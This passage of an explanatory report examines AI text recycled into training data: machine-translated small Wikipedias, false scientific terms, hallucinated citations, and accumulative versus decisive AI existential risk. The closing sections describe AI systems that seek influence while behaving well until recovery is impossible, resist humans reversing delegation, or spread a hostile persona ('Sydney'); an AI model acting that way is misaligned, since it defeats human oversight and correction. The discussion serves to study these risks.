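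Prevalence also differs from the AI-written share of a training set. Developers filter and reweight what they take from Common Crawl, and they train on words instead of pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30.2% of pages with 300 words or more contained AI text, compared with 15.2% of those with fewer than 150. Before any filtering, pages with AI text probably account for a larger share of words than of pages. Humans wrote some of those words, because an AI-edited page counts in full.

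Harm depends on what the AI text replaces and who relies on it. In the search experiment by Yu and colleagues, AI-written articles came to fill most of the top results, but answers stayed about as accurate as before. A web with 24% AI text could be better than the earlier one if most of that text were careful editing, or worse if most of it were unchecked copies of a few sources. Even if AI text were very rare overall, it could do serious damage in a small part of the web, such as a language with only a few thousand pages.

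## Machine-translated Wikipedias in small languages

Greenlandic, the official language of Greenland, has about 60,000 speakers. People of all ages use it for everything from daily conversation to text messages, so it is not a dying language. It had its own Wikipedia for about twenty years, but hardly any Greenlanders wrote for it.

Jacob Judah (2025) investigated the Greenlandic Wikipedia for *MIT Technology Review* in *How AI and Wikipedia Have Sent Vulnerable Languages into a Doom Spiral*. When Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned Greenlandic, began running the site about four years earlier, it had some 1,500 articles, almost all of which he went on to delete. People who didn't speak the language had written nearly all of them, and a growing number had pasted in the output of translation programs. The articles contained basic grammatical mistakes, meaningless words and random strings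 of letters, and one gave Canada a population of 41. Greenlandic often expresses in one long word what takes English a whole sentence, so a program that gets part of a word wrong can easily produce one that doesn't exist.

More machine-written articles followed, and on 12 September 2025 Wikimedia's Language Committee, which decides whether language editions open or close, accepted a proposal to close the site. The committee's statement, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, first cites the lack of a community. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and the site had hardly grown in five years. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and people in Greenland seemed to have a negative view of the project. Experimental machine translators, and later tools such as Google Translate, had "frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language",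 and a single administrator had to find and delete this text.

Machine translation was therefore only part of the reason for the closure. A few dozen active speakers could have corrected or deleted the same articles. The committee sent any remaining content to the Incubator, a Wikimedia site for drafting new language editions, so Greenlandic speakers could still restart the project. Closing the site did not remove its articles from datasets that developers had already downloaded.

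### Estimates for other languages

Volunteers on four African-language editions told Judah that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine itself audited the edition in Inuktitut, a related language spoken in Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages. The volunteers' figures are informal, and the Inuktitut figure includes pages that were only partly machine-translated.

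Researchers can more easily tell how an article was made than whether anyone corrected it. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) flagged 44 of the 106 Swahili articles in its sample (41.5%) because they came from Wikipedia's built-in translation tool or from accounts that looked like bots. The share was 15% for Hindi and at most 7% for most European languages. The true share of uncorrected translation in Swahili could be higher or lower, because some flagged articles may have been carefully corrected and the method misses text pasted in from other translation programs.

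*How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev et al., 2024) applied filters meant for messy web text to every non-English Wikipedia. The filters removed text in the wrong script, along with duplicate and near-duplicate articles. They took out 29% of articles but only 12% of characters, because most of the removed articles were short. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles, many of which contained only the word *Ìtokasí* ("Reference").

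These filters catch some machine translation, such as an Assamese article on Alexander Fleming that was mostly copied from English, but they can't measure it. A mistranslated article in the right script passes if no other article resembles it. Much of the nonsense in the Greenlandic edition would probably have passed too. Tatariya and colleagues say that such text is hard to find in small languages without human readers.

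### From a bad article to a bad translator

The loop starts when someone machine-translates an English article into a language they don't know and publishes the result. Readers of a large edition soon notice the mistakes, but a very small edition may have no readers who would catch them.

A developer then collects text in that language to train a new model. Wikipedia is often one of the few public sources, and developers usually treat it as a good one. They typically repeat Wikipedia articles several times in the training data of large language models, according to *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024). Google apparently trained mBERT, an early multilingual model, on the unfiltered Wikipedia in Cebuano, a Philippine language. Tatariya and colleagues' filters removed 80% of that edition's 6.1 million articles, most of them probably written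 by bots.

Wikipedia also influences which other web pages developers keep as training data. Tatariya and colleagues note that a widely used program for identifying a page's language was trained on Wikipedia, and that some quality filters favour pages that resemble it. If a language's Wikipedia articles are bad, these tools could reject good pages from other sites or accept more bad ones.

The new model learns the mistakes as normal usage. People use it to translate more articles, and the next developer collects those as well.

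The same number of bad translations affects a small edition much more than a large one. If 1,000 of an edition's 2,000 articles are bad translations, and all articles are equally long, half of the text is bad. In an edition of 7 million articles, about the size of the English Wikipedia, the same 1,000 would be one article in 7,000. If all the bad articles use the same wrong word for "election" and all the good ones use the right word, both words appear equally often in the small edition, and a model trained on it has no statistical basis for favoring the right one.

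Other text in the language can dilute the errors. If half of a Wikipedia's articles are bad, they make up 40% of the training text when Wikipedia supplies 80% of it, and 2.5% when Wikipedia supplies 5%. In the simplified setting that Amin and colleagues studied, learning slowed once more than half of each round's new data was synthetic. English is far from that share, but a language with one small encyclopedia and few other websites could reach it.

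Volunteers can reduce the damage much faster by deleting bad articles than by writing good ones. To cut the share of bad articles in the small edition from a half to a tenth, they would have to write 8,000 good articles or delete about 890 bad ones. They would still need someone who can read the language to identify the bad ones.

### Machine translation across the web

Machine-translated text was common online long before ChatGPT. Thompson and colleagues assembled 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages from web pages that Common Crawl archived between December 2017 and February 2020. Every sentence had at least one apparent translation elsewhere on the web, and they grouped the sentences that were translations of one another. The more languages a group contained, the worse the translations were.

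| Languages in the group | Share of sentences | Average translation quality | English sentences classed as conversation or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 40.1% |

The last three rows add up to 57.1%. This figure doesn't measure how much of the web machines translated, because the collection leaves out every sentence without a translation. In the underlying archive, only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French sentences had one.

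Mass translation was more common in small languages. In the ten languages with the least text, a sentence appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues searched the web for some of the widely translated English sentences and found that most came from low-quality advice articles, such as six tips for new boat owners. They suspect that publishers wrote these articles in English and machine-translated them into many languages to earn advertising money. Someone learning a small language from the web would therefore be reading bad translations of low-quality articles.

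The evidence for small languages is partly indirect. Thompson and colleagues scored quality only for translations among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. For the 36 smallest languages, they couldn't calculate what share of all sentences had a translation, and they don't expect their results to hold for languages that no translation program supported.

Developers use a program called LASER to find sentence pairs that look like translations of each other, which then serve as training examples. The study also found that LASER scored machine translations about 2.8 points out of 100 higher than professional human translations for closeness to the original. Developers who keep the best-rated pairs will tend to keep more machine output, which could strengthen the loop.

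### Whether newer programs help

Translation programs are much better than they were when the oldest of those pages went online, but the old translations are still there. They will keep doing damage unless someone replaces them with better translations or developers filter them out. Nobody seems to have compared the quality of a small Wikipedia before and after the newer programs arrived, so it isn't known whether those programs have done more good than harm.

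Some small languages have gained little so far. In October 2026, Ali Mehdi of Heritage Lab said that ChatGPT still answered Inuktitut questions "in gibberish" (Baker, 2026, *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*). Heritage Lab, a company in the Inuit region of Nunavik in northern Quebec, makes its own Inuktitut translation tool, and Mehdi's remark is an observation rather than a test result.

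For large languages, the errors have become harder to see. A speaker of Greenlandic can see at once that a string of random letters is wrong, but a reader needs the book to find a false page reference. The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with language models. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes a draft about the French La Bourdonnaye family that cited a page of a book for the family's origins. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, found that the page did not mention the family. To avoid picking out bad cases, Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list and found more errors, including swapped sources and unsourced sentences.

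### Which parts of the loop have evidence

Machine translations can fill a small Wikipedia, as in the Greenlandic case, and developers train models on such editions, as they did with mBERT. Tatariya and colleagues provide some evidence that poor text in these editions makes models worse. In three tests, models trained on filtered Wikipedias mostly did as well as or better than models trained on the unfiltered ones, with the largest gains for the weakest editions. However, the filters mainly removed duplicates and placeholders, so the gains don't show how much harm mistranslated sentences do.

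No one appears to have traced an error from a translation program into a Wikipedia article, then into a training set, and finally into the output of a later program. ChatGPT's bad Inuktitut doesn't prove that this happens, because a model that had seen only a little Inuktitut would write it badly even if all of that text were perfect. A more direct test would be to train the same translation program twice, with and without the machine-translated articles, and have fluent speakers grade the results.

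### Rules on AI-written articles

Wikipedia's language editions set their own rules, and several large ones banned AI-written articles in 2026. The German edition did so in February, with nearly two thirds of the votes, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that editors of the English edition accepted a policy on 20 March against using language models to write articles. The previous rule had covered only articles generated "from scratch", according to Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026). Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition had already been able to delete obviously machine-written, unchecked articles without the usual week of discussion.

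All of these rules allow translation. The English policy, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), lets editors use a language model only to suggest basic corrections to their own writing and to translate articles from other Wikipedias into English. Translators must know the original language well enough to confirm that the translation is right, and they must check the sources. The Ukrainian edition adopted a similar guideline in May, which requires translators to know both languages and check the result carefully, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026).

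English Wikipedia editors added a stricter rule for the Open Knowledge Association's translators. A translator who receives four warnings within six months for content that fails a source check faces a block after the next such error. Other editors may then delete that person's work without checking it piece by piece, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

These rules work only where there are people to enforce them. The English policy covers translations into English, so it doesn't stop anyone from adding a bad translation to the Yorùbá or Inuktitut edition. A small edition could adopt the same policy, but if almost none of its editors speak the language, hardly anyone could meet the requirement or notice when others broke it.

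### The case for starting with machine translation

An encyclopedia with no articles has little to offer readers, and without readers it is unlikely to find editors. Supporters of machine translation argue that a rough draft gives people something to read and correct, and that correcting takes less time than writing. The benefit could be large for languages with few texts online. Robin Anawak, a researcher in Iqaluit who is developing an Inuktitut translation tool, told Baker that AI has enormous potential to help people learn the language and use it online.

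Jonathan Zimmermann, the founder of the Open Knowledge Association, makes a similar case for translation with human review. He accepts that errors occur, but says translators check their text against the cited sources and senior editors review samples. After the complaints, the association added a second language model that compares each draft with the original. Zimmermann says this model supplements the human check.

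The argument depends on whether correction keeps up with translation. According to its job advertisement, the association expects 5 to 20 articles a week from each translator, although Zimmermann says there is no fixed quota. At that rate, one person could produce the 1,000 articles in the earlier example in one to four years. If volunteers correct ten articles a week while someone adds 20, the backlog grows by about 500 a year. The drafts would do little harm if they stayed in the Incubator until a speaker approved them.

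Small editions can maintain good quality. Tatariya and colleagues sorted Wikipedias into four quality groups, and the best group includes those of 113 of the languages with the least training data. They take this as a sign of dedicated moderators. But fluent mistranslations could pass the filters behind this ranking unnoticed. Heritage Lab involved speakers even earlier, building its Inuktitut translator with community members so they could check its accuracy before others relied on it.

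## False terms and references that persist in the scientific literature

No one has yet traced a mistranslation from a small Wikipedia into a model and then into the model's output. Errors in scientific papers are easier to trace because papers have dates, named authors and reference lists, but researchers have usually documented only part of an error's route.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

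Scanning electron microscopy, which makes images with a beam of electrons, is a standard laboratory technique. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is meaningless, but it has appeared in published papers. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell and colleagues (2025) looked for its origin and tested whether language models had learned it.

The false term "vegetative electron microscopy" appears to come from two unrelated mistakes. The journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed its articles in two columns, and the software that digitised two articles from the 1950s read across the gap, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later, the term appeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. The Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so the writers or their translators probably confused them. By April 2025, the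 academic search engine Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the term.

The team gave the models snippets of the old articles to continue. GPT-3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 consistently produced the false phrase, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that the team concluded GPT-3 had probably learned the phrase from the web archive Common Crawl.

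| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Digitisation created the phrase | The scanned text contains it | demonstrated |
| A Persian mix-up brought it into the Iranian papers | The two words are nearly identical | inferred |
| Some models learned it | They complete the old passages with it | demonstrated |
| They learned it from Common Crawl | GPT-3 trained on Common Crawl, GPT-2 and BERT did not | inferred |
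| AI writing tools put it into recent papers | It became more common in the 2020s | inferred |

GPT-3 was much larger than the two older models and was trained on other collections besides Common Crawl, so Common Crawl is only the most likely source. The last step is the weakest, because a model that had memorised the scanned articles could complete them correctly without ever using the phrase in a new manuscript, and an author could have copied the phrase from an earlier paper.

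Elsevier defended the phrase before correcting one paper, while a Springer Nature journal retracted another in a disputed decision. Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil" that is nearly impossible to remove. Developers could delete every page that contains it from their training data, but they would also delete the pages that explain the mistake, from which newer models may already have learned that the phrase is nonsense.

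### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a Swedish medical researcher, planted a false term as an experiment, which Stokel-Walker (2026) described in *Nature* under the title *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*. In early 2024, her team uploaded two fake studies of an eye condition called bixonimania to a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review. She chose the name because no doctor would call an eye condition a mania, a psychiatric term. The supposed author was listed as working at the non-existent Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, and the results included the statement "this entire paper is made up".

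Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini later described bixonimania as a real condition caused by too much blue light, according to Agarwal (2026), in *Scientists make up fake illness with 'lying loser' author*. Three researchers at an Indian medical institute then cited the preprints as legitimate sources in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, which retracted their paper once the hoax came out, as *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports. The researchers may have got the references from a chatbot or from their own search, but they evidently hadn't read the preprints carefully.

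It is hard to tell from the assistants' answers alone whether they had learned the term in training or found the preprints by searching. An error that came from searching would be easier to correct.

According to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, chatbots might have given a user the false diagnosis "last year", which suggests that their answers have since changed. If so, the publicity probably helped, since a search for bixonimania now leads to articles about the hoax, but most errors never get such coverage.

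### How many references are invented

The bixonimania preprints existed, but many papers now cite works that nobody wrote, usually because an author accepted a chatbot's suggested reference without looking it up.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, made the broadest measurement. They checked the titles of 111 million references against databases, using 2.5 million papers from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social sciences) and PubMed Central (published biomedical papers). A real title can fail to match because of a typing error or a gap in the databases, so they took the share of unmatched titles before ChatGPT as the normal error rate and counted only the excess.

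By August 2025, this excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most of the increase came from papers with a few unmatched references among many real ones. On arXiv, subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more invented references (correlation 0.44).

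An audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, gives a much lower figure. It found 4,046 fabricated references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

Both studies found that the number of invented references rose steeply from mid-2024, but their totals differ widely. The PubMed Central papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled had about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% means roughly 14 invented references per 100 papers. The *Lancet* audit found about 0.6 per 100 papers, even in early 2026. It counted only references individually identified as fabricated, so it probably missed many. The excess that Zhao and colleagues calculated would include the effect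 of anything else that made references harder to match after 2022.

A third estimate suggests that the audit's count is too low. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) worked with the company Grounded AI, whose software ranked about 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked. *Nature*'s journalists checked the top 100 by hand and found 65 with at least one reference that didn't seem to exist. Those 65 are about one in 60 of the 4,000 publications, and the 3,900 that the journalists didn't check may include more. At a rate of one in 60, more than 110,000 of the year's publications would have such references.

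Automatic checking can also fail without anyone noticing. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found 13 fabricated references in 50 surveys of AI research, all in four of the surveys. The first version of that audit had extracted no references from 16 of the 50, including three of the four that contained fabrications.

Invented references have also increased at computing conferences. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. At SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, confirmed fakes rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026).

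Newer models may produce fewer fake references. In 2023, 55% of the references in literature reviews by ChatGPT were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely made up a reference. Models did worse on a harder test in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where they had to supply the missing reference for a specific passage without web search. The five models released in 2026 invented a reference in 35.3% of their responses. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of all 26 models, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time.

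### Copied or invented again

If models stop inventing references, the fakes already in print will matter only as far as people and programs copy them. Authors do copy faulty references to real papers. *GhostCite* (2026) describes one such reference that appeared in 16 papers at three leading AI conferences. It also traces another error from one prominent paper to later papers that copied it.

The evidence on non-existent papers is harder to interpret. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) traced citations of an article he never wrote. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* reports that a non-existent paper credited to Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva had 43 citations on Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers were dated before ChatGPT, so people may have made the first false citations, although Tay doubts that the dates are reliable.

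Models can invent the same reference or name independently, so repetition alone doesn't prove copying. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* argues that the reference credited to Williamson and Piattoeva is a predictable combination of real authors, a real journal and common keywords. Models also tend to reuse certain names for invented experts. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports on a study that found the names "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen" in hundreds of separate AI-generated documents, where they were given to volcano experts, podcast hosts and academic co-authors.

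The experiment by Topaz and colleagues suggests the opposite. Fifty of their test passages had been published with a fabricated reference. When the models made up a reference for these passages, it nearly always differed from the published one, and only 0.1% of the identifiers matched. The models were therefore not reproducing the published fakes, and the same context did not reliably lead to the same fake. A distinctive false title that recurs word for word is more likely to have been copied than invented again, while a title made of stock phrases could be either.

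Zhao and colleagues also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that seem to exist only in reference lists. Their main estimate leaves out some of these because they accepted a title as real if several papers had consistently cited it, so a fake that spread widely enough would pass. Some invented references are clearly copied from other papers, but nobody has measured what share.

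### What journals, conferences and arXiv have done

Most of the new measures apply before publication. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Authors can't resubmit those papers. Springer Nature withdraws submissions with invented references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions.

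For the 2026 ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for manual checks. The organisers rejected every paper in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference, but would not say how many papers they rejected.

The preprint server arXiv now bans authors for a year if it catches them submitting AI-generated work, according to Maiberg. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* that arXiv has also decided to cap the number of papers one person can submit. Before these measures, its moderators rejected a disproportionate share of manuscripts with invented references, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of such references still got through.

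Evidence on how well journals catch bad references seems contradictory. Grounded AI's chief executive, Joe Shockman, says its software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Both findings could be true if journals mostly keep out invented references by rejecting whole papers. The preprint comparison includes only accepted papers, whose reference lists evidently received little checking.

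Corrections after publication are rare. Topaz told 林 (2026), in the Chinese-language article *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that 98.4% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had been neither corrected nor retracted. Many were recent, so some corrections may still come. Journals can correct errors quickly when the right person notices them. In January 2026, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac reported a garbled reference to his own work in the *International Dental Journal*, and the journal corrected it in March.

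### Why corrections lag behind copies

People were citing non-existent sources long before language models. Someone adds a false nickname for an animal to Wikipedia, a journalist copies it, and a Wikipedia editor later cites the newspaper as proof. Tay calls this loop "citogenesis", after a cartoon in the web comic *xkcd*. Scholars have also spread false references without Wikipedia. The publisher Elsevier once made up a reference to show authors its preferred format, and nearly 400 papers cited it, as Harzing (2019) recounts in *The phantom reference strikes again*. The count later passed 500.

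A correction normally changes one document. If 43 papers cite a non-existent work and one journal corrects its paper, the other 42 still cite the work. Google Scholar may also keep an entry for it, because it creates records for some cited works that it can't find. These records are useful for old books and other material that isn't online, but they can also list an invented paper with a title, an author and a citation count.

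A retraction doesn't change a model that has already trained on the paper. The developer would have to remove the paper and its copies from the data and retrain the model. An assistant with web search could find the retraction, but it could also find the copies. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to locate the fake paper credited to Williamson and Piattoeva, it confidently said that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes found a social media post exposing the fake.

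Copied citations also look like independent confirmation. Suppose a reader thinks a reference is as likely to be fake as real, and that an author who checks references is ten times as likely to cite a real work as a fake one. If three authors cite the work after checking it independently, the odds that it exists rise to 1,000 to 1. If two of them copied the reference from the third, the odds are only 10 to 1, and if the third took it from a chatbot without checking, the odds stay even. The reader sees three citations in every case. Tay cites a 2003 estimate that only about 20% of authors read the papers they cite, so copied references were common well before chatbots.

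Automation makes every step of this loop faster and cheaper. A chatbot can invent the reference, write the paper that cites it, and tell the next author that it is real. It can also produce the missing source. The study that Maiberg describes found 1,655 records by invented authors on Zenodo, a research repository. All had genuine digital identifiers, so a checker that tested only whether an identifier works would accept them.

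Software can also prevent invented references. In a design Tay describes, a search tool retrieves passages from a curated database, each with its own code. After a claim, the model writes only the passage's code, and an ordinary program checks the code against the database and inserts the full reference. The model can't make up an author or a title because it never writes one. It can still attach a real paper to a claim that the paper doesn't support, an error that Zhao and colleagues consider more common than invented references and much harder to detect.

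## Slow harm compared with sudden catastrophe

A false reference or a bad translation does little damage by itself. Research on *existential risk* from AI, the possibility that it causes humanity to die out or decline beyond recovery, has mostly ignored harms of that size and usually focuses on a single overwhelming event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that many smaller harms could together end just as badly. She supports this with reasoning and an invented scenario but no measurements, so her conclusion depends on whether her premises are right.

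### Two hypotheses

Kasirzadeh uses the term *decisive* hypothesis for the view that existential risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. Her main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a system told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources and kills anyone who might switch it off.

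Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up, "gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". No single system reaches every part of society. Several AI systems each disturb some part of it, and the disturbances make one another worse. The argument has six premises:

1. Many AI systems cause harms that are limited in size and place.
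2. Economies, governments and armed forces depend on one another, so harm to one spreads to the others.
3. These harms weaken a society's ability to correct itself faster than people can restore it.
4. Below some level of resilience, a shock that society would once have absorbed starts a chain of failures.
5. Such a shock eventually comes.
6. Society never recovers from the collapse.

The cases of recycled text support the first premise. They support the second more weakly, by showing that errors do pass between scanned journals, models and new papers. The third is much harder to establish because people also fix problems. Wikipedia's volunteers delete bad articles, and some journals now reject papers with invented references. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries but assumes that the overall trend is downward.

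Her scenario, the "perfect storm MISTER", takes its name from the initials of its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By 2040, convincing forgeries have made it hard to verify public documents or even messages from friends. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents, markets crash, and riots begin. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate, governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

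Most of the false information in this scenario comes from people who intend to deceive. Recycled text could add to the confusion, but the scenario does not require it.

### Losing the ability to check

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow failure that needs no deception at first. Machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure, and these can differ from what people want. Persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true, and reducing a feeling of uncertainty is easier to measure than increasing knowledge. People correct the measures for a while, but eventually the systems become too complex for human reasoning to correct. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

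The 100-step rewriting experiment is a small example of such a gap, because choosing the version readers approved of more would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

Christiano's post also describes a sudden catastrophe, in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until society can no longer recover from their failure. This scenario requires AI systems with aims of their own, but harm from recycled text does not. One of his warnings applies more widely, though. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to prepare for a large one.

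Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, even if no AI system plots against anyone. The result could be a disaster without a collapse, in which society is rich and orderly but its citizens can no longer influence it.

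Kulveit and colleagues' main example of recycling is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The researchers accept that this did little harm, but the case suggests that recycling can spread behaviour as well as false facts.

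They also expect that officials will struggle to review decisions made by AI systems, and may need other AI systems to do it. The document-editing experiments give some reason for concern about relying on AI reviewers, because GPT 5.4 was poor at judging whether edited documents still matched their originals.

### Seven points of comparison

| Feature | Sudden catastrophe | Accumulating harm |
|---|---|---|
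| Trigger | One system or event | Many small causes, perhaps with a final shock |
| Speed | Too fast for a normal response | Slow, but possibly with an abrupt end |
| Visibility | Obvious once it is under way | Each step looks ordinary |
| Attribution | Often traceable to one system or developer | Spread over many people and programs |
| Reversibility | Little or no chance to try again | Easier early than late |
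| Who has reason to act | Governments and leading developers | Many people, each with a small stake |
| Evidence that would count | Dangerous behaviour in tests, near misses | A measured decline with a demonstrated cause |

Recycled text only partly fits the last column. Its triggers are small, like the scanning error behind "vegetative electron microscopy", but the harm is not always slow. In some of Druck and Smith's simulations, answers had collapsed by the second round, and much of the damage to edited documents came in occasional severe errors.

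Anyone who speaks the language can spot an invented word, but a missing qualifier is harder to notice. Even specialists have trouble tracing an error to its source, and they could show only some of the steps by which the microscopy phrase spread. Bixonimania was easy to trace because its inventor had planted it.

Slow harm can be as permanent as sudden harm. Errors are hard to remove from a trained model, and nobody can restore a detail once the last accurate copy is gone. Dependence on AI can also make harm hard to reverse. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano argued that once people have delegated enough work to AI systems, they will eventually be unable to reverse the change, because the systems doing nearly all the work won't want them to. An organisation would face a milder version of this problem if none of its remaining staff could check the originals.

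The two kinds of risk also call for different people to act. Kasirzadeh compares controlling superintelligence to nuclear non-proliferation, with central monitoring of a few developers. For accumulating harms, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. With recycled text, a developer has a direct interest in good training data, but a travel blogger who publishes an unchecked article loses almost nothing if it is wrong.

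To show that recycled text poses an accumulative danger, researchers would need to measure a decline in information that people rely on and trace that decline to the recycling. They would also need a case in which better information would have prevented a serious failure. The experiments and web measurements partly meet the first two requirements, but none of the cases meets the third.

### Thresholds

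A small, steady change in a cause can produce a large change in its effect. Suppose the volunteers of a small Wikipedia can correct ten machine-translated articles a week. They can keep up if the number of new ones rises from five a week to nine, but at eleven a week a backlog grows for as long as articles keep arriving at that rate.

If the growing backlog then discourages some volunteers, and the rest can correct only eight articles a week, the backlog will keep growing even after the number of new articles falls back to nine a week. Kasirzadeh's fourth premise requires a threshold of this kind for a whole society, beyond which undoing the last small increase doesn't undo its effect. Nobody has measured where that threshold would be.

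Degraded information can also do harm by making the response to an emergency more likely to fail, even if it did nothing to cause the emergency. Suppose a certain kind of emergency has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and the response fails 5% of the time when officials have good information and 20% of the time when they don't. Worse information then raises the yearly chance of a failed response from 0.1% to 0.4%. There is an 82% chance that no such emergency happens in a given decade, so people could rely on the worse information for years without discovering the added risk. Christiano likewise expects an unrecoverable failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

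### Two models of knowledge collapse

Economists and political scientists have studied thresholds like these with formal models. Their models cover both the text people read and what people choose to learn, so they are not limited to recycled text.

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2025) uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a progressive narrowing of the information available to humans. As The Decoder explains in its report on the paper, if someone asks what causes inflation and a model answers "monetary policy", the answer isn't made up, but it leaves out the other explanations.

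In Peterson's model, the truth is a distribution with somewhat heavier tails than a bell curve. Each person chooses between a full-price sample from the whole distribution and a cheaper AI-assisted sample that leaves out the tails. Public knowledge is an estimate based on the 100 most recent samples. With the default settings, a 20% discount on AI-assisted samples leaves public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as no discount does.

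The rule about recent samples matters a great deal because it discards older knowledge, much as the *replace* experiments discarded older training data. A community that kept its old samples would lose less. People in the model can also prevent the collapse by paying for the full range of information, but they do so only if they think the missing part is worth the price.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, start from the fact that people often learn two things at once. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system and also learns something that would help other programmers. Their model assumes that:

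- a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation, and the second is useless without the first
- effort produces both kinds, but people consider only their own benefit when deciding how much effort to make
- AI gives advice about a person's own situation and adds nothing to general knowledge
- general knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

Better AI advice therefore improves decisions today but gives people less reason to learn, so they contribute less to the knowledge that everyone shares. If X is the precision of general knowledge, A is what the present generation adds through its efforts, and s is the amount of change in the world, the next generation inherits

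X_next = 1 / [1/(X + A) + s]

With X = 1 and s = 0.2, an addition of 0.25 keeps knowledge at 1. If nobody makes any effort, knowledge falls to 0.83.

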